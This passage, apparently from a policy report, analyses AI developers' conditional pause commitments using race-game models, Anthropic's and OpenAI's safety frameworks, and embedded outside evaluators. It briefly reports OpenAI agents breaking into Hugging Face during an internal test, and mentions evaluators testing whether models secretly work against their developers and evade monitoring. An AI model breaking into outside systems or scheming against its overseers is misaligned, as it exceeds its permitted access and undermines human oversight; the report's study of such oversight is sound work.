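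Chinese developers gave little sign of slowing down. They released 16 models in one month around the time of Amodei's appeal, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, and an engineer who worked on DeepSeek's latest models said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. The state newspaper China Daily described the American companies' proposal as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance", Tom's Hardware reported. In the same article, China Daily said that China and the United States should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, and it welcomed their planned dialogue on AI safety. A company estimating the chance of Chinese restraint in the next few months should therefore put it close to zero, though an agreement between the two governments over several years is more likely.

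### Race games in the laboratory

Experiments show how people respond to a rival's choices when the payoffs are known exactly. The closest to the situation in this report is Fernández Domingos and Han's game of Safe and Unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the game with language models as players and gives its full rules.

A race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, because each round from the fifth on has a 20 percent chance of being the last. Every round, each player earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A player also moves one step by choosing Safe and 1.5 by choosing Unsafe. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split them. The winner then loses everything with a probability equal to the maximum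 risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) times the fraction of rounds in which it chose Unsafe. The loser always keeps its points from the rounds.

The table gives the expected points, calculated from these rules, for a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| The player | Its opponent | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
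| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent risk, the game is a Deadlock. Unsafe scores higher whatever the opponent does, and two Unsafe players score slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, a player limited to always playing Safe or always playing Unsafe does best by matching its opponent, as in an assurance game. Players can also mix the two, which makes a mutual pause fragile. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Its expected score is 99.4 points even at the highest risk, compared with 59 for always playing Safe, and always playing Unsafe also scores far lower.

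In a comparison that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, raising the risk from 60 to 90 percent made no clear difference to how people played. Their exploratory analysis linked later Unsafe choices to a player's own first move. For companies, this would suggest that a rival that began by racing may be hard to win over later.

The original game has two players, while the version with language models has up to five, so it can show the effect of a single holdout. In a four-player round, a Safe player earns nothing if everyone is Safe, loses 0.11 points if one rival is Unsafe, 0.20 if two are and 0.27 if all three are. These losses grow almost in proportion to the number of Unsafe rivals, as in the formula for the matching share. The prize, however, can be lost to just one rival. Four players who always choose Safe get 25 points each, but a single Unsafe rival takes all 100, even if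 the other two rivals stay Safe.

Pham and colleagues tested seven models and found no common strategy. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to risk, to an opponent's moves and to falling behind. Adding players did not shift their choices steadily in one direction. Before interpreting the choices, the researchers checked whether the models could follow the game. Some recited the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or just relabeling the two choices, could change how they played. Simulations with language models are therefore a poor way to estimate whether a particular company will match a pause.

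Human players are better evidence, but they differ from companies in ways that matter here. Pham and colleagues write that the game "does not model a real AI company in full". A player sees what the opponent did when each round ends, whereas a company may not know that a rival has delayed a training run until the rival announces it. Companies can also negotiate, sign contracts and lobby for laws, and their executives answer to boards and investors.

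The finding that players who fall behind take more risks may apply best to AI companies, because a company that trails has the same reason to take risks. Google kept releasing models while the two leaders held back, and Chinese developers, who were further behind, released many more. But Google and the Chinese developers also had ordinary commercial reasons to release models, and a handful of companies in one autumn is too little evidence to separate those reasons from the effect of trailing.

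## Commitments that loosen or bind according to competitors' conduct

A developer that cannot predict what its rivals will do can make its promise depend on their conduct. It might promise to stop only while they also stop, or reserve the right to relax its safeguards once a rival has released an equally dangerous system. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted clauses of this kind, and the wording largely determines how much each company can lose by keeping its promise.

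### Four forms of promise

| Form | The promise in short | What the developer does at first | What changes that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | We will stop | Stops | Nothing that rivals do |
| Release | We will stop unless others go ahead | Stops | A rival goes ahead |
| Pact | We will stop if the others do | Carries on | Evidence that the others have stopped |
| Marginal risk | We may relax if a rival's model already poses the risk | Keeps its safeguards | A rival releases a comparably dangerous model |

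An "unconditional" commitment does not depend on what rivals do, but it can still depend on test results or on the developer's own judgment. Amodei made one in passing in his November essay, writing that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Under both release and pact clauses, a developer holds back only as long as its rivals do. But two developers with release clauses both pause at the outset, and neither has a reason to resume until it sees the other do so, whereas two developers with pact clauses both carry on, each waiting for the other to stop first. In the simulations by Fernández Domingos and Han, the most successful players at the highest risk began with Safe and then responded to their opponent's last move, much like a developer with a release clause. Under a release clause, however, a false report of a rival's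 training run can end a pause that both sides wanted to keep.

Developers in a pact could avoid the waiting problem if each promised to stop on a set date, provided all the others had signed the same promise by then. Everyone can see who has signed, and nobody has to stop first. Neither Anthropic's clauses nor OpenAI's work this way.

### Anthropic's pause pledge and its replacement

According to Semafor, Anthropic's original policy was to halt training once a model crossed a set threshold, unless the company was sure the model was safe. A rewrite in October 2024 made the rules more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

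Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was never bound as tightly as this suggests. He said it could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He said many readers took the pledge for an unconditional promise, and conceded that it had been easy to get that impression. Anthropic still had to rewrite its policy in public to get out of the pledge, which is harder than deciding privately that a condition no longer holds.

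Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a rewrite released on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry-wide measures.

The two lists are similar for less capable models but differ greatly for the most capable. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections, including software that blocks dangerous requests, and expects to meet the standard it recommends to everyone. If a model could automate AI research, the recommended standard is much higher. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that no user, not even one backed by a leading state, could use or steal the model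 to cause a catastrophe, and that neither malicious employees nor the model itself could cause one. For such models, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of the models' behavior and published risk reports, but it does not guarantee how safe they would be.

Anthropic has in effect kept the commitments it expected to manage alone and made the most demanding ones conditional on what its rivals do. Its stated reason is that total risk depends on every developer, so one company's pause might leave the world less safe. But the measures it would not promise alone include those most likely to stop a release or a training run, and a developer worried only about cost would have divided its commitments in much the same way.

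Under Anthropic's recommendations, rivals' conduct would also affect how much a developer spends on security. Security requirements would be based on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide regime. Developers inside the regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights, so each could spend less on security. The saving would probably be small as long as hostile states remained outside.

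### The three competitor clauses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, keeps version 3.0's three competitor clauses word for word in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The two clauses that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress has doubled, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and progress seems likely to speed up further.

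| Heading in the appendix | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it does |
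| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

The clause on Anthropic's lead can release the company from its commitment. The commitment takes effect only on clear evidence, but a change in Anthropic's belief about its lead is enough to end it. The policy does not define a significant lead. Since American developers are usually no more than a few months apart, Anthropic could seldom be sure that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. If it were sure, the clause could hold it back only for about as long as its lead lasted.

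The clause on competitors' safety measures is a pact about safeguards rather than speed. Anthropic must delay only if its protections are weaker than its competitors'. If Anthropic and its competitors had equally strong protections, they could all keep training at full speed without breaking the clause.

This pact binds Anthropic only if every competitor near the threshold meets the standard. Suppose there are four such competitors, each 80 percent likely to have strong safeguards, and Anthropic has an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each one that does. If these chances are independent, the pact takes effect only 17 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent if Anthropic could see everyone's safeguards perfectly. Developers that are far behind do not count, which makes the pact more likely to take effect at first, but more competitors must meet the standard as those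 developers approach the threshold.

These two clauses do not cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers reach the threshold within a few months of one another and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic would then have no clear lead and no pact to join, so neither clause would require a delay. Since April the policy has stated that the company may pause in cases the appendix does not cover, and version 3.4 adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic (2026) says the April change clarified a freedom it already had. As Amodei presented it, the six-week training delay in November was a use of that freedom. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its own safety and security progress by January, so the length did not depend on rivals.

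"General upleveling" is the only clause that a single rival can trigger, and it is the weakest. It resembles Amodei's Race to the Top, but it covers only practices that would cost Anthropic no more than they cost the rival. If a small competitor adopted a safeguard that would be much more expensive for Anthropic because it has more customers, Anthropic would not have to follow.

### Who decides whether a condition is met

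Anthropic decides whether a condition applies, though the appendix acknowledges that the company will often lack the information to determine this and will have to use its best judgment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decides how to interpret and apply it. That officer and the chief executive approve each risk report and make the final decision on any resulting development or deployment plans. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

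Anthropic faces a stricter process if it decides to go ahead largely on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the risk report. If Anthropic also judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, the report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic has also promised to disclose when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If it ended a delay because rivals had caught up, it would probably have to rely on the argument that its models add little danger, and so would need both approvals.

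Outside reviewers can dispute Anthropic's account of its competitors, but the policy does not require the company to wait for their agreement. Anthropic must commission an external review if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

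Anthropic also defines the threshold that triggers the delay clauses. In early February 2026, two weeks before it published version 3.0, it judged that its Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a research-automation threshold in the old policy. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 then set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April Anthropic specified that this meant doubling overall progress, not researchers' productivity, which would be easier to double. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

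There are good reasons for these changes. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, and Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of self-improvement that keeps accelerating, which it admits has been hard to define. But both changes ruled out interpretations under which Anthropic would have reached the threshold sooner, and the company would bear the cost of any delay that followed. How Anthropic measures progress became a pressing question in the autumn, when METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A small difference in measurement could decide whether the clauses apply.

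### OpenAI's adjustment provision

OpenAI made its own framework's requirements depend partly on rivals' conduct ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for reducing severe risks to an acceptable level, but it also allowed OpenAI to loosen requirements. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Critics singled out that line, according to Fortune (2025). The matching passage of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is headed "Marginal risk".

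OpenAI attached four conditions to such an adjustment. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* highlighted the condition about overall risk.

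Public acknowledgment is the easiest of these conditions to check from outside, because outsiders can see whether a developer announced an adjustment. The promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI stood at 80, and a rival released a dangerous model at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41, and another developer with the same rule could do the same by citing the same rival, but nobody could use the rule to go below 40. Without that condition, developers could keep lowering their safeguards in response to one another. Even with it, the whole industry could end up just above its least careful member.

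Anthropic's delay clauses create an obligation if all the relevant competitors behave well, whereas OpenAI's provision allows, but does not require, OpenAI to drop part of an existing obligation if one developer behaves badly.

The provision was probably still in force in late 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On August 18 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, Axios reported. It was still applying the framework on September 1, when it placed Astra at the Critical cybersecurity level and linked to the April 2025 version in its explanation. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes how the company contains, tests and monitors its models, from research to public release. A rewritten framework could keep, tighten or drop the provision.

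*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes OpenAI's August pause to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra's abilities, neither of which concerns rivals' safeguards.

### What each form does to cost

The table gives a developer's loss under each form of commitment in the two-firm model, compared with both firms racing. It uses α = 2, β = 1.9 and a pause of 0.1 units of time. The release clause figure is for a developer that notices halfway through the pause that its rival has carried on.

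| Form | Loss if the rival carries on | Loss if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 18% | 1% |
| Release | 9.5% | 1% |
| Pact | 0 | 1% |
| Marginal risk | 0 to 18%, depending on when the rival releases a dangerous model | 1% |

A release clause limits what a developer loses when a rival doesn't match its commitment by ending the commitment. The size of the loss depends on how quickly the developer learns what its rival is doing. If it learned after a quarter of the pause, it would lose 5 percent, and if it never learned, it would lose the full 18 percent. A pact clause avoids this loss because the commitment doesn't start unless the rival matches it.

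A marginal-risk clause helps a developer only against careless rivals. If a rival releases a dangerous model early without comparable safeguards, the developer can relax its own safeguards and sell a competing product soon afterward. The clause doesn't apply when a rival gets ahead with safeguards as good as the developer's, so the developer bears the full disadvantage of being slower.

A pact clause that costs nothing while rivals race becomes costly once they stop, because the developer could then earn 22 percent more by racing than by keeping its word. The developer therefore has the most to gain from judging the evidence of a pause too weak when all its rivals have paused. Anthropic's requirement of "strong evidence" protects it from being tricked into a pause, but it would also give a less scrupulous company an excuse to keep racing.

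Conditional clauses can also change what rivals do, which is the best economic argument for them. In the two-firm game with a 14 percent shared loss, a rival facing an unconditional pause earns 1.050 by racing and 1.000 by pausing, so it races, and the developer that paused earns 0.778. If the developer will resume as soon as the rival races, the rival earns only 0.950 by racing, so it pauses. A conditional promise can therefore cost less to keep than an unconditional one and produce more restraint.

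The threat to resume changes the rival's choice only in cases like this one. If there is no shared loss, the rival races anyway, because both firms earn more that way. If the shared loss is 25 percent, the rival pauses when the developer pauses, even if the developer would never resume. Between those levels, the threat works only if the rival expects the developer to discover a breach. If the rival earns 1.050 while its breach is secret and 0.950 afterward, it earns more by cheating than by pausing whenever it can hide the breach for more than half the period.

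### Whether a lone pause makes things worse

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that the least careful developers could set the pace. It adds that responsible developers would then lose the ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument against pausing alone holds only if a careless developer is close behind and the pause lasts long enough for it to catch up. It is a good reason to refuse a long unilateral pause, but it does not justify refusing one shorter than the pausing developer's lead. Anthropic's clause on leads follows this logic by requiring delay while the lead lasts. The clause also requires clear evidence of the lead, which goes further than the argument supports, because it lets the company carry on when it thinks it is probably ahead.

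Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can also make this argument, and probably most of them do consider themselves more careful. Each can then justify continuing by saying that stopping would leave the frontier to the others. Williams and Freund worry that other companies might use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures.

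Marginal-risk arguments are stronger for the spread of dangerous knowledge than for loss of control over an AI system. If a rival already offers a model that gives anyone instructions for a weapon, a second model with the same knowledge adds little risk, unless it reaches many more people. But if two developers each run an independent 5 percent risk of losing control of a system, the chance of at least one such accident is 9.75 percent, so the second developer nearly doubles the danger. The models discussed earlier differ in the same way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the most capable firm, so a follower adds nothing to it, while in Gan's model every lab adds to the risk.

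### The dispute over version 3.0

Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from hard commitments and from "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. He answered that the policy had never bound the company that tightly, since Anthropic could always revise it and had said when it might. On this view, version 3.0 made the company's position clearer.

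That defense describes the text fairly, but it does not settle whether the old wording was useful, because a company that has to abandon a public pledge damages its reputation even if a clause in the pledge allows it. Williams and Freund narrowly sided with Karnofsky because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. They value the new roadmaps and risk reports for their transparency but note that these still rely largely on self-reporting. They think whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

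In June 2026 Anthropic advocated a mechanism through which the leading developers could slow or pause frontier training together, to give alignment research and institutions time to adapt, according to a summary by Fudan University. It also warned that one lab pausing alone would accomplish much less. Its research institute planned to bring together governments, scientists, civil society groups and competitors to discuss how the mechanism could work. Calling for a mechanism is a weaker commitment than promising to pause once one exists, because it leaves open which developers must join and for how long.

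The competitor appendix could answer those questions, but so far its pact covers only safeguards. Anthropic may add rules about speed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October 19 roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development. The roadmap suggests that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address how quickly research proceeds.

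Amodei's November essay gives three reasons against a full halt: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first depends on what rivals do. Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi, taking up a request by the writer Scott Alexander, asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that every relevant party joined. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would still oppose it, and thinks that if so, he should say that his other two objections are enough.

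How to interpret any competitor clause depends on whether the company would stop if all its rivals did. If it would not, its rivals are not what prevents it from stopping, and a pact offers it nothing it wants. Amodei said in January that he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined, but he was answering a question on a conference stage. He now advocates a slower pace, which is much less than an indefinite pause, so he could consistently reject an indefinite pause and still sign a pact to slow down.

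Mowshowitz is equally doubtful about Amodei's unconditional promise to stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognize that point and then act on it. He also worries that any of the companies could game their risk reports. He points out that Anthropic already has a compliance framework for California's AI safety law and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, and he takes this as a sign that companies will write one version for the law and another "for real". One advantage of keeping them separate is that a competitor clause in the voluntary policy cannot loosen a legal requirement.

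## How developers could check that rivals are holding back

Anthropic's two delay clauses depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, and most of that evidence is inside the competitors. If a rival held back in secret, a developer would still lose less by pausing, because the rival would not have a better model to win customers with. But the developer would not know this when it decided whether to pause. In the two-firm model with β = 1.9, it would expect pausing to reduce its profit by 18 percent when the actual reduction would be 1 percent, so it would probably not pause. A rival's pause can therefore persuade a developer to pause too only if the developer can see it.

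### What is visible from outside

Withholding a model is easy to check, because anyone can look at what a company sells. From April to June 2026, competitors could see that Anthropic was not selling Mythos to the general public. They knew less before April, because Anthropic had such models about two months before it published any results.

A postponed training run looks the same from outside as one that starts on time, because only the developer knows when it meant to start. The best evidence outsiders have of Anthropic's delay is its prospectus, and private companies do not file prospectuses.

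Releases are also a poor guide to how fast a company is progressing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model put the company's progress at 1.7 times its earlier pace. METR's figure was 1.9 times because it also counted new, unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. A rival judging from releases whether Anthropic had slowed down could have made the same mistake.

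### How long a lead can stay secret

In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model used so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. They then consider a version in which a firm sees what its rival has built only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag L. AI models earn money and create risk only once they are deployed. Both firms start by pacing at the speed of safety research, g. Each keeps pacing as long as everything it can see of its rival is consistent with pacing, and it races permanently once it sees that the rival has not been pacing.

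Suppose one firm races in secret from the start. For L units of time after the cheater's first faster-built model goes on sale, its rival still sells models built while pacing. Even after the rival's faster-built models arrive, the cheater keeps a lead of (1 − g)L, because neither firm can move faster than racing speed.

Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5 again, with a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever the more capable firm is above the safety threshold. In multiples of current profit,

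value of racing in secret = (1 − e^(−2.4L)) ÷ 2.4 + e^(−2.4L) ÷ 2.9

The first term covers the period when the rival's products still come from paced development, and the second covers everything afterward. Later income loses value at a rate of 2.4 in the first period and 2.9 in the second. Each rate is the discount rate plus the hazard, minus the growth rate of profits. The second rate is higher because the rival's progress then slows the growth of the cheater's profits.

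Pacing together is worth 0.4 to each firm. The value of cheating by racing depends on L, the lag before the rival notices. At a lag of zero, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as when both firms race. It is worth 0.382 at a lag of 0.3 and 0.410 at a lag of 1, so of these three lags, a firm gains by cheating only at the longest. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 0.61, which Fudenberg and Koh call L*. A firm that raced unnoticed for that long would earn 36 percent more in the race that followed than in a level race.

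The same calculation at other hazards gives the longest lag at which pacing can last.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag, L* |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

Shortening the lag lets firms pace at lower levels of risk. With a lag of 0.61, pacing requires a hazard of at least 0.9, while with a lag of 0.09, a hazard of 0.6 is enough. The lag matters only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, the two cutoffs from the section on joint pauses. Below 0.5, pacing fails even if firms can see everything. Above 1.0, a firm would be worse off racing against a rival that paces, even if the rival never found out. Racing by both firms also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so better information makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

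The model does not show how many months developers can wait, because its time unit has no fixed length. If a unit were a year, two racing firms' profits would grow 2.7-fold a year, and L* would be about seven months. But the discount rate would then be 300 percent a year, and racing would carry a 59 percent annual risk of disaster. The assumption that only deployed models create risk is also doubtful, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. If hidden models can cause the disaster too, secret racing is more dangerous for the cheater, and pacing could survive a longer lag.

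### Pledges with penalties

The only penalty in Fudenberg and Koh's model is the rival's return to racing. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a penalty for developers who break a promise to work safely. In its model, two developers race for a large prize and choose in each round whether to work safely. Safe work costs money and moves a developer one step forward. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it further, but a developer that always works unsafely risks a setback that wipes out all its gains.

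Before the race, each developer may pledge to work safely, and the pledges take effect only if both developers make them. If a developer breaks its pledge, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that imposes this penalty also loses some speed. A developer that refuses to pledge may work unsafely without penalty.

Whether the pledge is useful depends on the risk of a setback. If Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as Safe work, there are three cases:

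- Below a risk of 33 percent, both developers do better if both work unsafely, and a penalty for all unsafe work would only hold them back.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, both would do better if both were safe, but developers who copy whatever succeeds drift toward Unsafe.
- Above 78 percent, Safe work wins without help.

Han and colleagues found that pledges with penalties produced more safety at middle levels of risk than punishment alone. Pledges also avoided the harm that blanket punishment does at low risk, because developers could decline to pledge. However, Han and colleagues count only the developers' gains and losses, which makes racing at low risk look better than it should. If a disaster could also hurt other people, safety would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

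Someone also has to impose the penalty, and some players in the model keep their pledge but leave the punishing to others. In one example, a cheater slows from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5, while the developer that punishes it slows from 1 to 0.7 and soon overtakes the cheater. In another, punishing slows both developers by the same amount, so the honest one stops moving and the cheater wins at half a step a round. An outside institution avoids both problems because it is not in the race.

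Han and colleagues let players punish a breach soon after it happens. But with their numbers for a race of 100 steps and the cheaper punishment, a cheater that hides its conduct for 37 rounds finishes first even though it is punished from then on. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the penalty deters cheating only if someone discovers the breach early enough.

### Embedded evaluators

An outside evaluator who works inside a company can see its models before it deploys them. Fudenberg and Koh write that this would in effect shorten or remove the lag, and they name METR as an example of such an evaluator. Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He called this the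 key step for verifying any commitment to pace, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

By mid-October, six METR employees had computers, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, except that they could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It could require narrow redactions, and METR could object to them in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of three tiers, needs Anthropic's approval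 to publish.

On November 5, METR published two documents about Anthropic, both from work that began on August 12, a month before Amodei's promise. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described that work as separate from the embedded evaluators. The documents therefore show what an outsider with deep access can find out, but not yet whether the September promise works.

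The first document contained the estimate of Anthropic's speed, which METR said was plausibly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would give rivals a roadmap.

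Pacing is difficult to verify because the facts that would prove a company's speed can also help its competitors speed up. But rivals only need the answer to a narrower question, such as whether a company started a large training run before a certain date, and an evaluator could publish that answer without the evidence. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator's judgment. METR acknowledges that the public already has to do this more than is ideal.

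The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), checked one of Anthropic's own judgments. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy appeared to have been crossed. If she means the test of whether progress has doubled, her reading is directly relevant to the two competitor clauses that can require a delay.

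OpenAI's program started later and is narrower. On November 16 it announced agreements with four organizations:

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems |
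| Transluce | The quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. The evaluators will see things outsiders never do, including source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But none of the four firms has been assigned to report how fast OpenAI is training new models, so a rival would learn little from their work about whether OpenAI had slowed down.

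Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they do not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention the pledge. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

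Critics also question how independent the evaluators are, since the companies choose them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Rivals would also not risk losing sales by relying on an assessment from their competitor's business partner.

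### What evaluators can confirm

| Commitment | What outsiders can see | What an embedded evaluator could add |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a model off the market | That nobody can buy it | Whether a finished model exists and how capable it is |
| Postponing a training run | Only what the company announces | The dates of runs and the earlier schedule |
| Waiting 14 days before using a model in capability research | Nothing | Records of who used the model and for what |
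| Delaying once a model crosses a threshold | The company's published risk report | Whether the company judged its model correctly |
| Delaying because competitors have strong safeguards | Competitors' published claims | Little, unless evaluators also work inside the competitors |

METR has shown that an outsider can determine when training runs end. It identified three unreleased Anthropic models and dated the end of their training to July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Confirming that a company postponed a run would also require its original plan, which the company could write with a delay in mind. A promise to start no run above a certain size before a fixed date would be much easier to check.

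The 14-day wait would be harder to check, even with full records, because safety work is exempt and an evaluator would have to decide whether a project that served both safety and capability broke the rule.

How quickly evaluators report matters as much as how much access they have. METR published its findings 12 weeks after it began work at Anthropic, and by then a six-week pause would have been over. Fudenberg and Koh define the lag as lasting until the rival learns of a breach, so an evaluator who notices a breach at once but reports it months later hardly shortens the lag. Checking short pauses would require evaluators who can publish a brief confirmation every week or two.

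METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle compare the two closest competitors. It would have to make the comparison through its reports, since it could hardly share one company's secrets with the other. Other large American developers have promised to use outside auditors under the White House Accord, but auditors who review a company's safety controls may never look at its training schedule.

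Evaluators cannot reach Chinese developers. Amodei leaves them to the last step of his plan, coordinating with authoritarian governments to the extent possible, and warns that compliance will be hard to verify. Even without evaluators, the lag is probably shorter for them than for the American leaders, because they tend to release their best models quickly. But if they agreed to slow down, they would have a reason to start hiding what they had built.

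## The Frontier Model Forum, antitrust law and government backing

Evaluators can report that a rival has broken a promise, but they cannot set a common limit or punish anyone for exceeding it. An organization that could do both would give a developer much better reason to expect its rivals to match a pause. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate because most of the leading American developers already belong to it.

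### The Frontier Model Forum

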